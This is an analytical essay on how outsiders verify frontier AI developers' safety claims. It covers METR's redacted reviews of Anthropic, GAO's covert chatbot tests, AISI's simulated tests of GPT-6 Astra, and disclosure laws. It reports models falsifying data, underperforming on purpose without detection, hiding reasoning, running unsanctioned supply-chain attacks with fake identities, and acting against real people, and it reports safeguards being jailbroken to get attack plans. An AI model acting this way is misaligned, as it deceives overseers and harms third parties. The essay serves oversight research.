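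Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this threshold as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as writing that, from her reading of the evidence and Anthropic's policy, the company appears to have crossed the threshold already.

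METR published the evidence in a companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Rodriguez adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

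Readers can examine little of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing confidential information. According to Rodriguez, METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

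These redactions matter more than those in the October 2025 report because the evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Most experts would agree with a reviewer who saw that a hidden number was clearly below a threshold, but another expert might well have disagreed about ambiguous evidence, and nobody outside the two organisations can check.

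ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot and that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he defended the redactions, arguing that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

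This argument is reasonable for the methods that made Anthropic faster, since competitors could copy them, but it is harder to assess for the rest of the redacted evidence. Commercial and safety motives also both favored withholding, so labeling each redaction would reveal little about which motive mattered more. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which made the information more commercially valuable and more interesting to investors.

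Both reviews also came late. METR published its finding about the early warning threshold on November 5, about 16 weeks after the report's July 15 cut-off and 12 weeks after Anthropic published it. The October 2025 review, by contrast, came out on the same day as the report it covered. A late review can still correct the record, but it is less useful to someone who had to decide in August whether to rely on the company's assessment.

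### What companies could control

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study published in May, is especially frank about the limits of METR's work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report on all four after the companies decided which confidential information METR could disclose.

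The outside reviewers concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. They did not think the agents could have made these deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them.

The companies could leave the study without a public announcement until they approved the use of their confidential information. METR does not say whether any company left. If a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked the findings, readers would not know. The participants could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR disclosed these changes only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without notice.

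METR also held back to protect its relationships with the companies. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR lists these relationships among its reasons for such judgements, though a careful reviewer might have left out those claims anyway.

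METR replies that the pilot was still an improvement on earlier evaluations because METR had more direct access to confidential information and more editorial independence. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes for accuracy or to add information. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure standards for future assessments.

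The table compares these terms with those of four of METR's reviews of Anthropic.

| Publication | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Check the text before publication under a confidentiality agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| March 2026 review | Redact the text or veto publication | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Leave silently, and redact or anonymise its own information | METR left out some supporting details |
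| October 20, 2026 review | Redact the text or veto publication | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after its feedback |
| November 5, 2026 assessment | Redact confidential information, with METR free to disclose that it had done so | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A company's right to veto publication makes a favourable review less reassuring even if the company never uses it, because readers cannot know whether they would have seen an unfavourable one. The published reviews may be a biased sample, as when a developer hires two reviewers and publishes only the better report. In March, Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so people would have asked why if the review had not appeared. They would have no reason to ask if a company withdrew from outside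 review without announcing it.

Some evidence also suggests that these arrangements do not prevent serious criticism. In May, METR published its finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November it published its finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold the company thought it had not reached. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, according to Scripps News. Criticizing a company therefore would not cost METR any fees, but it still depends on the companies for access, and they also give it free use of their models.

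### Claude's review of the August report

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 checked the August report against the company's internal records and reviewed the same misalignment section as Jurkovic and colleagues. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the model finished its review in 24 minutes and found no claim it thought was knowingly false.

According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, one of the model's objections was that Anthropic had completely removed the most informative incident, which left the public record poorer. Because Anthropic published the objection, readers know that the missing incident matters, which they would not have learned from a standard redaction footnote. They still do not know what happened or whether it would worry them more.

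Mythos 5 is a useful internal check because it could compare the report with far more of Anthropic's records than Jurkovic and colleagues could, who had only the internal report. It could also read those records much faster than any human team.

The model was not an independent reviewer, because Anthropic trained it, chose what it could read, wrote its instructions and decided whether to publish the result. It was also reviewing an assessment of its own safety. An honest model would write a favourable review of an accurate report, but a model hiding dangerous goals would have good reason to write one too, so a favourable review is weak evidence that the model is honest. Its specific criticisms are better evidence, because Anthropic could check them against the records and agreed with them.

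A model can also share its developer's blind spots or miss things, as an AI agent did when it searched Anthropic's old test runs for security incidents. In its March review, METR recommended that Anthropic use several different language models for important checks, ideally with people verifying the results. This would reduce the risk that models cooperate to hide a problem or that one model misses it. Using models from several developers would help more than using several versions of Claude, but Anthropic would have to either share confidential records with competitors' systems or use models it can host itself.

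### Anthropic's policy on redaction and external review

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi examines the version of Anthropic's safety framework that took effect in February 2026. The policy calls for a risk report every three to six months and says that Anthropic will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review of these reports, but it sets no deadline for doing so. Zvi reads the whole policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time, and concludes that it ultimately depends on trust.

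Anthropic has since changed the policy. Its August report lists updates to the scope of redactions and to how the company governs and reviews risk reports. Anthropic deserves some credit for listing them, because developers often fail to identify changes to their safety frameworks, but it still writes the rules for its own redactions.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, can request an external review of a risk report. Zvi notes that it had not requested one for the August report, and writes that in its position he would at least request one next time. METR reviewed two parts of that report anyway, but outside review is less dependable when it happens only because a developer and a reviewer agree to it.

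The choice of what to review also leaves gaps. METR's *Updates*, which lists the group's publications up to November 5, includes no review of the chapters on chemical and biological weapons in the February or August report. METR has mostly studied what AI systems can do on their own, so the omission may reflect its expertise. But the February chapter contains the redacted route to a weapon, and the August chapter discloses the gap in the biological classifiers. METR's agreement that other risks were low is not evidence about the route or the classifiers.

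## Independent testing of the system itself

A tester produces new evidence, whereas someone who reads an unredacted risk report still works mostly with evidence the developer chose to gather. If a developer reports that a safeguard blocks requests for help with a weapon, a tester can make such requests and may find a weakness missing from the developer's records. But the result applies only to the system the tester could access.

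### What each level of access can verify

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs will miss important problems. It calls for access to the model's weights and internal calculations, and to information about how the developer trained, tested and deployed it. Developers have since given some testers some of this access.

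The lowest level of access is an ordinary account on the public product. This is enough to refute a claim that the product's safeguards prevent some kind of harm, since one clear failure disproves it. It is much less useful for explaining results, because the tester cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or a classifier, or whether a poor answer means the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

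A tester who gets the model with its safeguards switched off can measure what the model can do and which requests it refuses on its own. Claims about capability thresholds need this test, because a classifier that blocks the test questions can make a capable model score poorly. The tester also needs the safeguards to estimate how often the public product would fail. CyberScoop reports that in 2025 OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and the models it uses for safety monitoring. Anthropic gave US and UK government researchers access to its classifiers as well as to Claude. A tester with both the unguarded model and the safeguards can try the same request with and without each safeguard to see which one blocks it.

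Reasoning traces, also called the chain of thought, help testers assess claims about why a model behaved well. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model in September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the results. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo could also read Astra's reasoning, which mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples across the tests at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

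A model's traces can more easily disprove a claim of good intentions than confirm it. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so without the monitors detecting it.

With access to the weights, a tester can examine the model's internal calculations or train it further to see whether a missing ability returns. This matters for claims that a model lacks some dangerous ability. In October 2026, AISI reported on protein models with public weights whose developers had filtered the training data for safety. It found the filtering effective, but not necessarily durable when someone trained the model further. Testers could not have checked that durability through a chat window. The access that CyberScoop lists for 2025 does not include weights, and developers have a good reason for caution,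 since each outside copy gives thieves another chance to steal the model. Letting testers run experiments on the developer's own computers would avoid this problem.

Finally, testing the model cannot settle claims about the company's operations. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms. Someone testing the public product during that time could have found the classifiers working well and still missed the gap. To find it, a tester would have needed internal records listing every way to access the models and the safeguards running on each.

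### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, used the lowest level of access in spring 2026. It tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers. Its report is dated October 16 and became public on November 18.

MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* describes how GAO tested four widely used platforms, which it chose using survey and web-traffic data. GAO randomly assigned two to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators used ordinary subscriber accounts and posed as people with limited knowledge of AI. They planned to stop once a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it, according to Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026).

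The investigators got past the safeguards on all four platforms in less than 12 hours and obtained usable information from each, though every platform refused some requests or otherwise triggered its safeguards. They checked the information with outside experts and visited some of the locations. GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable", meaning that a person could probably carry them out, whether or not the attack would succeed. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* notes mistakes, including inaccurate maps.

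These tests are good evidence that people with ordinary accounts could get past the safeguards on all four products, but almost no evidence of how often this happens. Each platform had only one test, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, and GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms.

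Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots had helped more than an ordinary internet search would have. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Anthropic's own biological weapons trial had included an internet-only group to make this comparison. Without one, GAO could show that the information was usable but not how much difference the AI made. OpenAI also asked which details had come from ChatGPT, since the investigators had drawn on outside sources and their own experience as well.

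OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and, by Brinsa's account, decided that three fell short of its current policy. About 99% of the responses therefore passed, yet GAO still obtained information it considered usable for an attack. OpenAI counted individual responses, while GAO judged what the investigators had by the end of the test. A refusal rate in a safety card is usually closer to OpenAI's measure.

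OpenAI then replayed the requests on Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. IBTimes UK points out that GAO's report did not independently verify this result. A replay is also an easier test than the original, because GAO's investigators chose their follow-up questions in response to the older model's answers and would presumably have adapted to Astra's too.

### AISI's simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra

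Before Astra's public release, AISI tested whether the model would stay within the limits of an assignment. The developer cooperated, and the classifiers meant to block cyberattacks were switched off for the test. Other language models simulated the results of everything Astra did, so its actions could not reach a real system.

Each simulation gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. AISI based the design on recent supply-chain attacks by models on real software projects. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. In the simulations, Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

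Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results AISI published on September 28. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that AISI used a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5, so its zero is weaker evidence than it looks. AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often, so greater skill at carrying out attacks may not fully explain its higher completion rate.

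The card gives different figures from AISI's testing. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled it out more explicitly, this fell to two in 500 (0.4%). The 12% and the 29.2% may come from different scenarios or definitions of an attack, so the change between them should not be treated as a trend. Clear instructions evidently helped a great deal, although two failures in 500 are compatible with a true rate of about 1.3%.

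Astra asked for permission in 81% of cases, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The only reply it received was an automated message telling it to use its judgement, and it sometimes went ahead. In some of those cases, it had first noted in its reasoning that the reply was automated, which AISI could establish only because it could read the raw reasoning.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacks only when it recognises a simulation, the tests provide little evidence about its behaviour in real environments. Such a model would still be safe only if it could reliably tell the two apart, and models from other developers have wrongly decided that parts of a real environment were simulated before acting outside their instructions.

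### Contradictions and differences in configuration

Astra's card and AISI's report seem to disagree about whether the new model is better than Sol at respecting limits. The table compares OpenAI's statements on this and other points with what outsiders found.

| OpenAI's statement | Outside finding | How they relate |
|---|---|---|
| Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope | Astra completed out-of-scope attacks in 29.2% of AISI's runs, and Sol in 6.3% | They conflict, if the statement applies to difficult cybersecurity work |
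| In OpenAI's own cybersecurity test, Astra never attacked a forbidden target, while Sol did in 55.4% of cases | The same AISI result | Both can be true, because the scenarios differed |
| OpenAI has strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions | AISI switched off the classifiers | AISI did not test this claim |
| Astra has reached the Critical level of cyber capability | Astra broke into AISI's hardened test network in every run it completed | They agree |
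| Astra handles requests for help with violent attacks more safely than Sol | GAO obtained attack plans from an earlier version of ChatGPT | GAO did not test Astra |

The results in the first row conflict because OpenAI and AISI tested Astra in different situations. Different safeguards cannot explain the conflict, because OpenAI also left out system-level safeguards when it tested whether Astra obeys restrictions. In its cybersecurity test, OpenAI placed two forbidden services near a very hard task. It also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. In AISI's test, the forbidden targets were on the internet and the instructions were less clear.

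OpenAI's results support the narrower claim that Astra overstepped less often than Sol in ordinary coding work and in several specific tests. That may matter most to a company that wants a coding assistant, but one that plans to run Astra on difficult security tasks should give more weight to AISI's result.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important things to know about the launch, and AISI's finding is not among them. The finding appears only in the body of the card, where readers on September 3 could learn that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment, but not that it did so more often than its predecessor, Sol. The comparison became public 25 days later, when AISI published its own account. OpenAI's internal tests can also detect this kind of problem. According to Eastern Eye, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because that model fell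 short on staying within its authorised scope.

Testing with the safeguards off can also support a developer's claim. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while Sol always failed. These results fit OpenAI's description of a model that can attack well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) urges caution for several reasons, including that there were no security staff to respond to the attack and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

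GAO's findings are harder to compare with any safety card. GAO did not say which platform produced which plan, and it tested versions available in the spring. Anthropic's capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons do not cover a conventional bomb or an attack on the grid. Anthropic's Fable 5 card describes breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", but this concerns a later model and a different kind of misuse. GAO did not refute that statement, although its results are a reason to ask how many hours it would take to break the safeguards.

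### The limits of testing

Testers often have very little time. Apollo had three days with Astra, and could read its reasoning for only two of them. It could not read Sol's reasoning at all, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being evaluated with that of GPT-5.5. A short test can also lead testers to underestimate a danger. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in ChatGPT Agent that year. CAISI at first thought they were useless to attackers, but after further analysis it built an attack that worked about half the time.

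Most deeper access also depends on the developer's permission. OpenAI's arrangements with CAISI and AISI are voluntary, and a developer that dislikes a tester's findings can offer less access next time. GAO could test the product without permission, as any customer would, but it could not examine its inner workings to see why the safeguards had failed. Government testers also may not publish their findings. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a 2024 US government exercise in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. The government never published the report on the exercise. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had wanted to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration.

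Failing to find a weakness is weaker evidence than finding one. Even if a system passes 300 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be about 1%, and that assumes the tests resemble real attempts. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for signs that four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed instances. But two of the models frequently refused to take part in some of the research, and a model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it. AISI also warns that its work on Astra tested only a small range of undesirable behaviour.

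Tests of what a model can do have the same asymmetry. AISI describes the Zero Energy results as a minimum, because better tools, a larger budget or human help might have improved them. If the models had failed, AISI could not have concluded that they were incapable of such an attack.

Testing can also cause harm. During a routine AISI evaluation in 2026, which involved seven models and 122 runs, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and has since changed its security. Developers therefore have reason to hesitate before giving outsiders a powerful model without safeguards, though the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that testing in-house does not remove the danger.

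### Publishing a verdict without the method

Like developers, testers must decide what to disclose. GAO withheld its prompts and techniques. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, describes a "rigorous internal debate" over whether to release the research at all.

A tester can still publish a good deal. Suppose two specialists spend 40 hours in June testing a product with all its safeguards running. They report that they got past its biological safeguards in three of five attempts, and that a biologist judged that the answers would substantially help a novice. They also report that after the developer changed the safeguard on July 10, they repeated the three successful attempts and spent another 20 hours on new ones, and all of them failed.

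This notice contains a verdict, a severity and a repair status, but an attacker would learn almost nothing from it about how to proceed. The severity has two parts, how much harm the answers could do and how much skill and time it took to get them. AISI has published the second part for some of its own work. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. These figures show that the safeguards improved, but that every system AISI tested was still vulnerable.

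The repair status should distinguish between a weakness that is still open, one that the developer says it has fixed, and one that the tester has tried and failed to exploit again. All four companies described improvements to their safeguards after GAO's tests, so the weaknesses found in those tests belong in the second category. A repair may block only the old attack, so the 20 hours of new attempts in the example are a better test than repeating that attack.

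Publishing even a verdict without details carries some risk while the weakness is unfixed, because attackers learn that their efforts could succeed. For software flaws, researchers usually give the developer a deadline, often 90 days, and publish when it passes. AISI has explored how far that practice can work for AI safeguards. Retraining a classifier may take longer than fixing an ordinary bug, so the deadline might have to be longer or the first notice vaguer. But there has to be a deadline, or a developer could keep the verdict secret by never finishing the repair.

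GAO's decision to leave the platforms unnamed is more debatable. While the tested versions were still in use, naming the platforms would have shown attackers which one to target. That reason weakened as the companies replaced those versions, and customers of all four platforms still cannot tell which findings apply to theirs. But names would also have encouraged people to rank the companies, and GAO's four tests cannot support a ranking.

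If a tester publishes a verdict but not the method, readers have to trust that the method exists and works. A second tester could repeat the attack in private and publish whether it succeeded. The first tester could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report, a short code that anyone can later use to check that nobody has altered the report. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but it proves only that the report existed, so it can't replace a second tester.

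The developer, unlike the public, needs to know the method to fix the weakness. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes Anthropic's letter asking GAO for any further detail it could share, so that the company could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. GAO could provide this detail in confidence without adding to its public report.

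## What the law requires developers to publish and lets them withhold

METR, Apollo and the government testers mostly saw what developers agreed to show them, but laws can make some disclosure compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start to apply in 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard because developers release the same models across the country. The European Union has its own rules, which treat the public and the regulator very differently.

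### The required minimum

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the California law, which applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. Most of the required contents are basic: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

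A developer with annual revenue above $500 million has to add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much third-party evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its safety framework. It also has to publish the framework and, within 30 days of any material change, the new version with a justification. But it doesn't have to list what changed, so the omissions that Zhu found in developers' changelogs could continue.

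A short card can meet these requirements. xAI's Grok 4.20 card briefly mentions unnamed outside evaluators, and this may well be an adequate summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law does not require developers to publish the number of tests, the margins of error or which results would have changed their conclusion.

The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The harm has to come from a single incident and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model also has to contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer could probably leave misuse like the bomb and power-grid attacks from GAO's tests out of its report, because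 a person would direct them and neither seems to involve one of the listed weapons.

New York and Illinois copied most of California's requirements. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's amended law closely tracks California's in many respects. New York adds that the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Illinois requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which should make cards easier to compare but won't add information to them.

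### Redactions and summaries

All three states let a developer remove text from the published documents if this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. "Necessary" is a fairly strict word, but the clause does not require the developer to weigh a trade secret against the public's interest in reading it. Anthropic's own policy does require this.

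A developer that redacts must keep the full text for five years. It must also describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This exception makes sense, because a precise description of a missing passage can reveal what was in it, but it also lets the developer decide how much to explain. The clause does not expressly require a mark where text is missing, so a developer might argue that one general statement at the end of a document is enough. METR could confirm that Anthropic had marked every cut in place, but the law may not require developers to do this.

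The duty applies when a developer publishes documents to comply with the law. It is unclear whether it also covers a long risk report that goes well beyond the legal minimum. If it does, Anthropic would have needed to say something about the two redactions it gave no reason for in its February report.

A more serious weakness is that the laws require summaries, which can leave out details without redacting anything. Suppose outside testers find 40 jailbreaks and the developer takes two months to fix them. If the developer writes a full account and then deletes the figures, it has made a redaction and must explain it to readers. If it writes from the start that "testers found some weaknesses, which we have addressed", it tells readers less and doesn't have to explain the omission. The redaction rules would not apply even in an extreme case, though the ban on misleading statements might cover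 one.

### Who may see the full text

SB 53 gives California no express right to read what a developer has redacted. Developers normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months, and it covers only their assessments, if any, of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. The five-year retention rule still preserves evidence for an investigation in which the attorney general can demand documents.

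New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the version Governor Kathy Hochul first signed, in December 2025, would have required large developers to give unredacted safety protocols to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and to hire an independent auditor every year. Hochul signed on condition that lawmakers amend the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

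The amended version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, contains neither requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that lawmakers dropped the audit. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can consider additional reporting or publication rules, including one requiring developers to send the office their frameworks. The office could perhaps use this power to recover some of the access that lawmakers removed.

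The EU relies much more on private reporting to a regulator. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but most of the other documentation it requires is to be kept ready for the authorities. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a model report, generally without redactions, by the time it releases the model. The report must justify the release and describe conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues found no such conditions in the three public reports they scored.

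The public receives a summary of the model report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. The developer can remove anything that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, for developers that follow the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What must the developer publish about safety?** | Its framework, and summaries of its risk assessments | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 | Summaries of its framework and model report, where necessary |
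| **On what grounds can it remove text?** | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | The same | Protection of safeguards and of sensitive commercial information |
| **Must it explain what it removed?** | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The same | The same | No comparable duty |
| **Who has an express right to the full text?** | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company, unless the regulator adds a rule | The auditor | The AI Office |
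| **What is the maximum penalty for a false statement?** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | For misleading answers to the Commission's requests, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### Illinois's annual audits

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of these developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, so no one can rely on it yet.

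The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

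The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, how it departed from the rules, and how good its internal controls are. The report also has to name the people who worked on the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest, and describe the method and the type of information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions".

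This arrangement is stronger than most of METR's reviews of Anthropic, because the developer cannot decline to be audited or veto publication. But the developer still redacts the auditor's report, and the state receives only the redacted copy. A private firm that the developer selects and pays will therefore have a right to read more than the Illinois attorney general does. The act exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests if the state obtains them, so lawmakers evidently expected that officials might get one another way.

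The audit also covers compliance, which is narrower than safety, so a developer that writes an undemanding framework and follows it should pass. But the section the auditor checks also limits redactions and bans false statements. The auditor is the only party with a legal duty to look into these matters for readers of a safety card, and could report that a redaction was unnecessary or that a published claim did not match the internal evidence.

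### California's two laws on auditors

On September 9, 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that one of them, AB 1405, creates a state registry of auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178 of that year's statutes.

The other law, SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and can reach conclusions free from control by the company it assesses. The agency must also have procedures for suspending an organization, for example for misrepresentations in its audit reports.

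The law does not require developers to hire one of these organisations, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework. Developers may still have a reason to take part, because an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

Each designated organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its own methods and funding and any changes to its application. It can redact these reports on much the same grounds as a developer. The law does not require it to publish its conclusions about a model. SB 813 may eventually help readers judge whether an auditor is competent, but they will still need the developer's cooperation to learn what the auditor found.

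### The unpublished federal framework

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily give the US government access to their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. The White House had finalised a framework for these reviews by the start of August but did not publish the text.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that there was no indication of when the White House might release the framework, and the text has apparently remained confidential since. Outsiders therefore don't know what standards the government applies. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. The public knows about the review of GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it. He called the process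 "productive", which could be true whether or not the review found a serious problem.

A Semafor columnist gives the security argument for this secrecy. Through the reviews, the government learns early what new models can do. That knowledge could be strategically valuable for cyberattack and defence, and a government would want to keep it private anyway. The columnist also plays down the idea that officials are hiding a rigorous standard, since the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

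The same column acknowledges the main criticism, which is that nobody accepts secret safety tests for cars or medicines. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has urged the White House to release the framework. Tim Harper of the center told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law and that the secrecy is part of a broader lack of transparency.

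The security argument is strong for test questions and for detailed results, from which a rival government could learn what American models can do. It is much weaker for the rest of the framework, because an attacker would learn very little from a list of the participating companies, the types of risk tested and the consequences of a bad result. The column's second point also weakens its first, because if the government has not yet developed demanding standards, it has less to protect by hiding them. Customers may assume that a model that went through federal review met some standard.

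### When a regulator publishes nothing

A regulator that reads the full text of a model report can help the public without publishing anything. A developer that knows the AI Office will read its report has a reason to check its claims more carefully, and the office can ask for changes before release.

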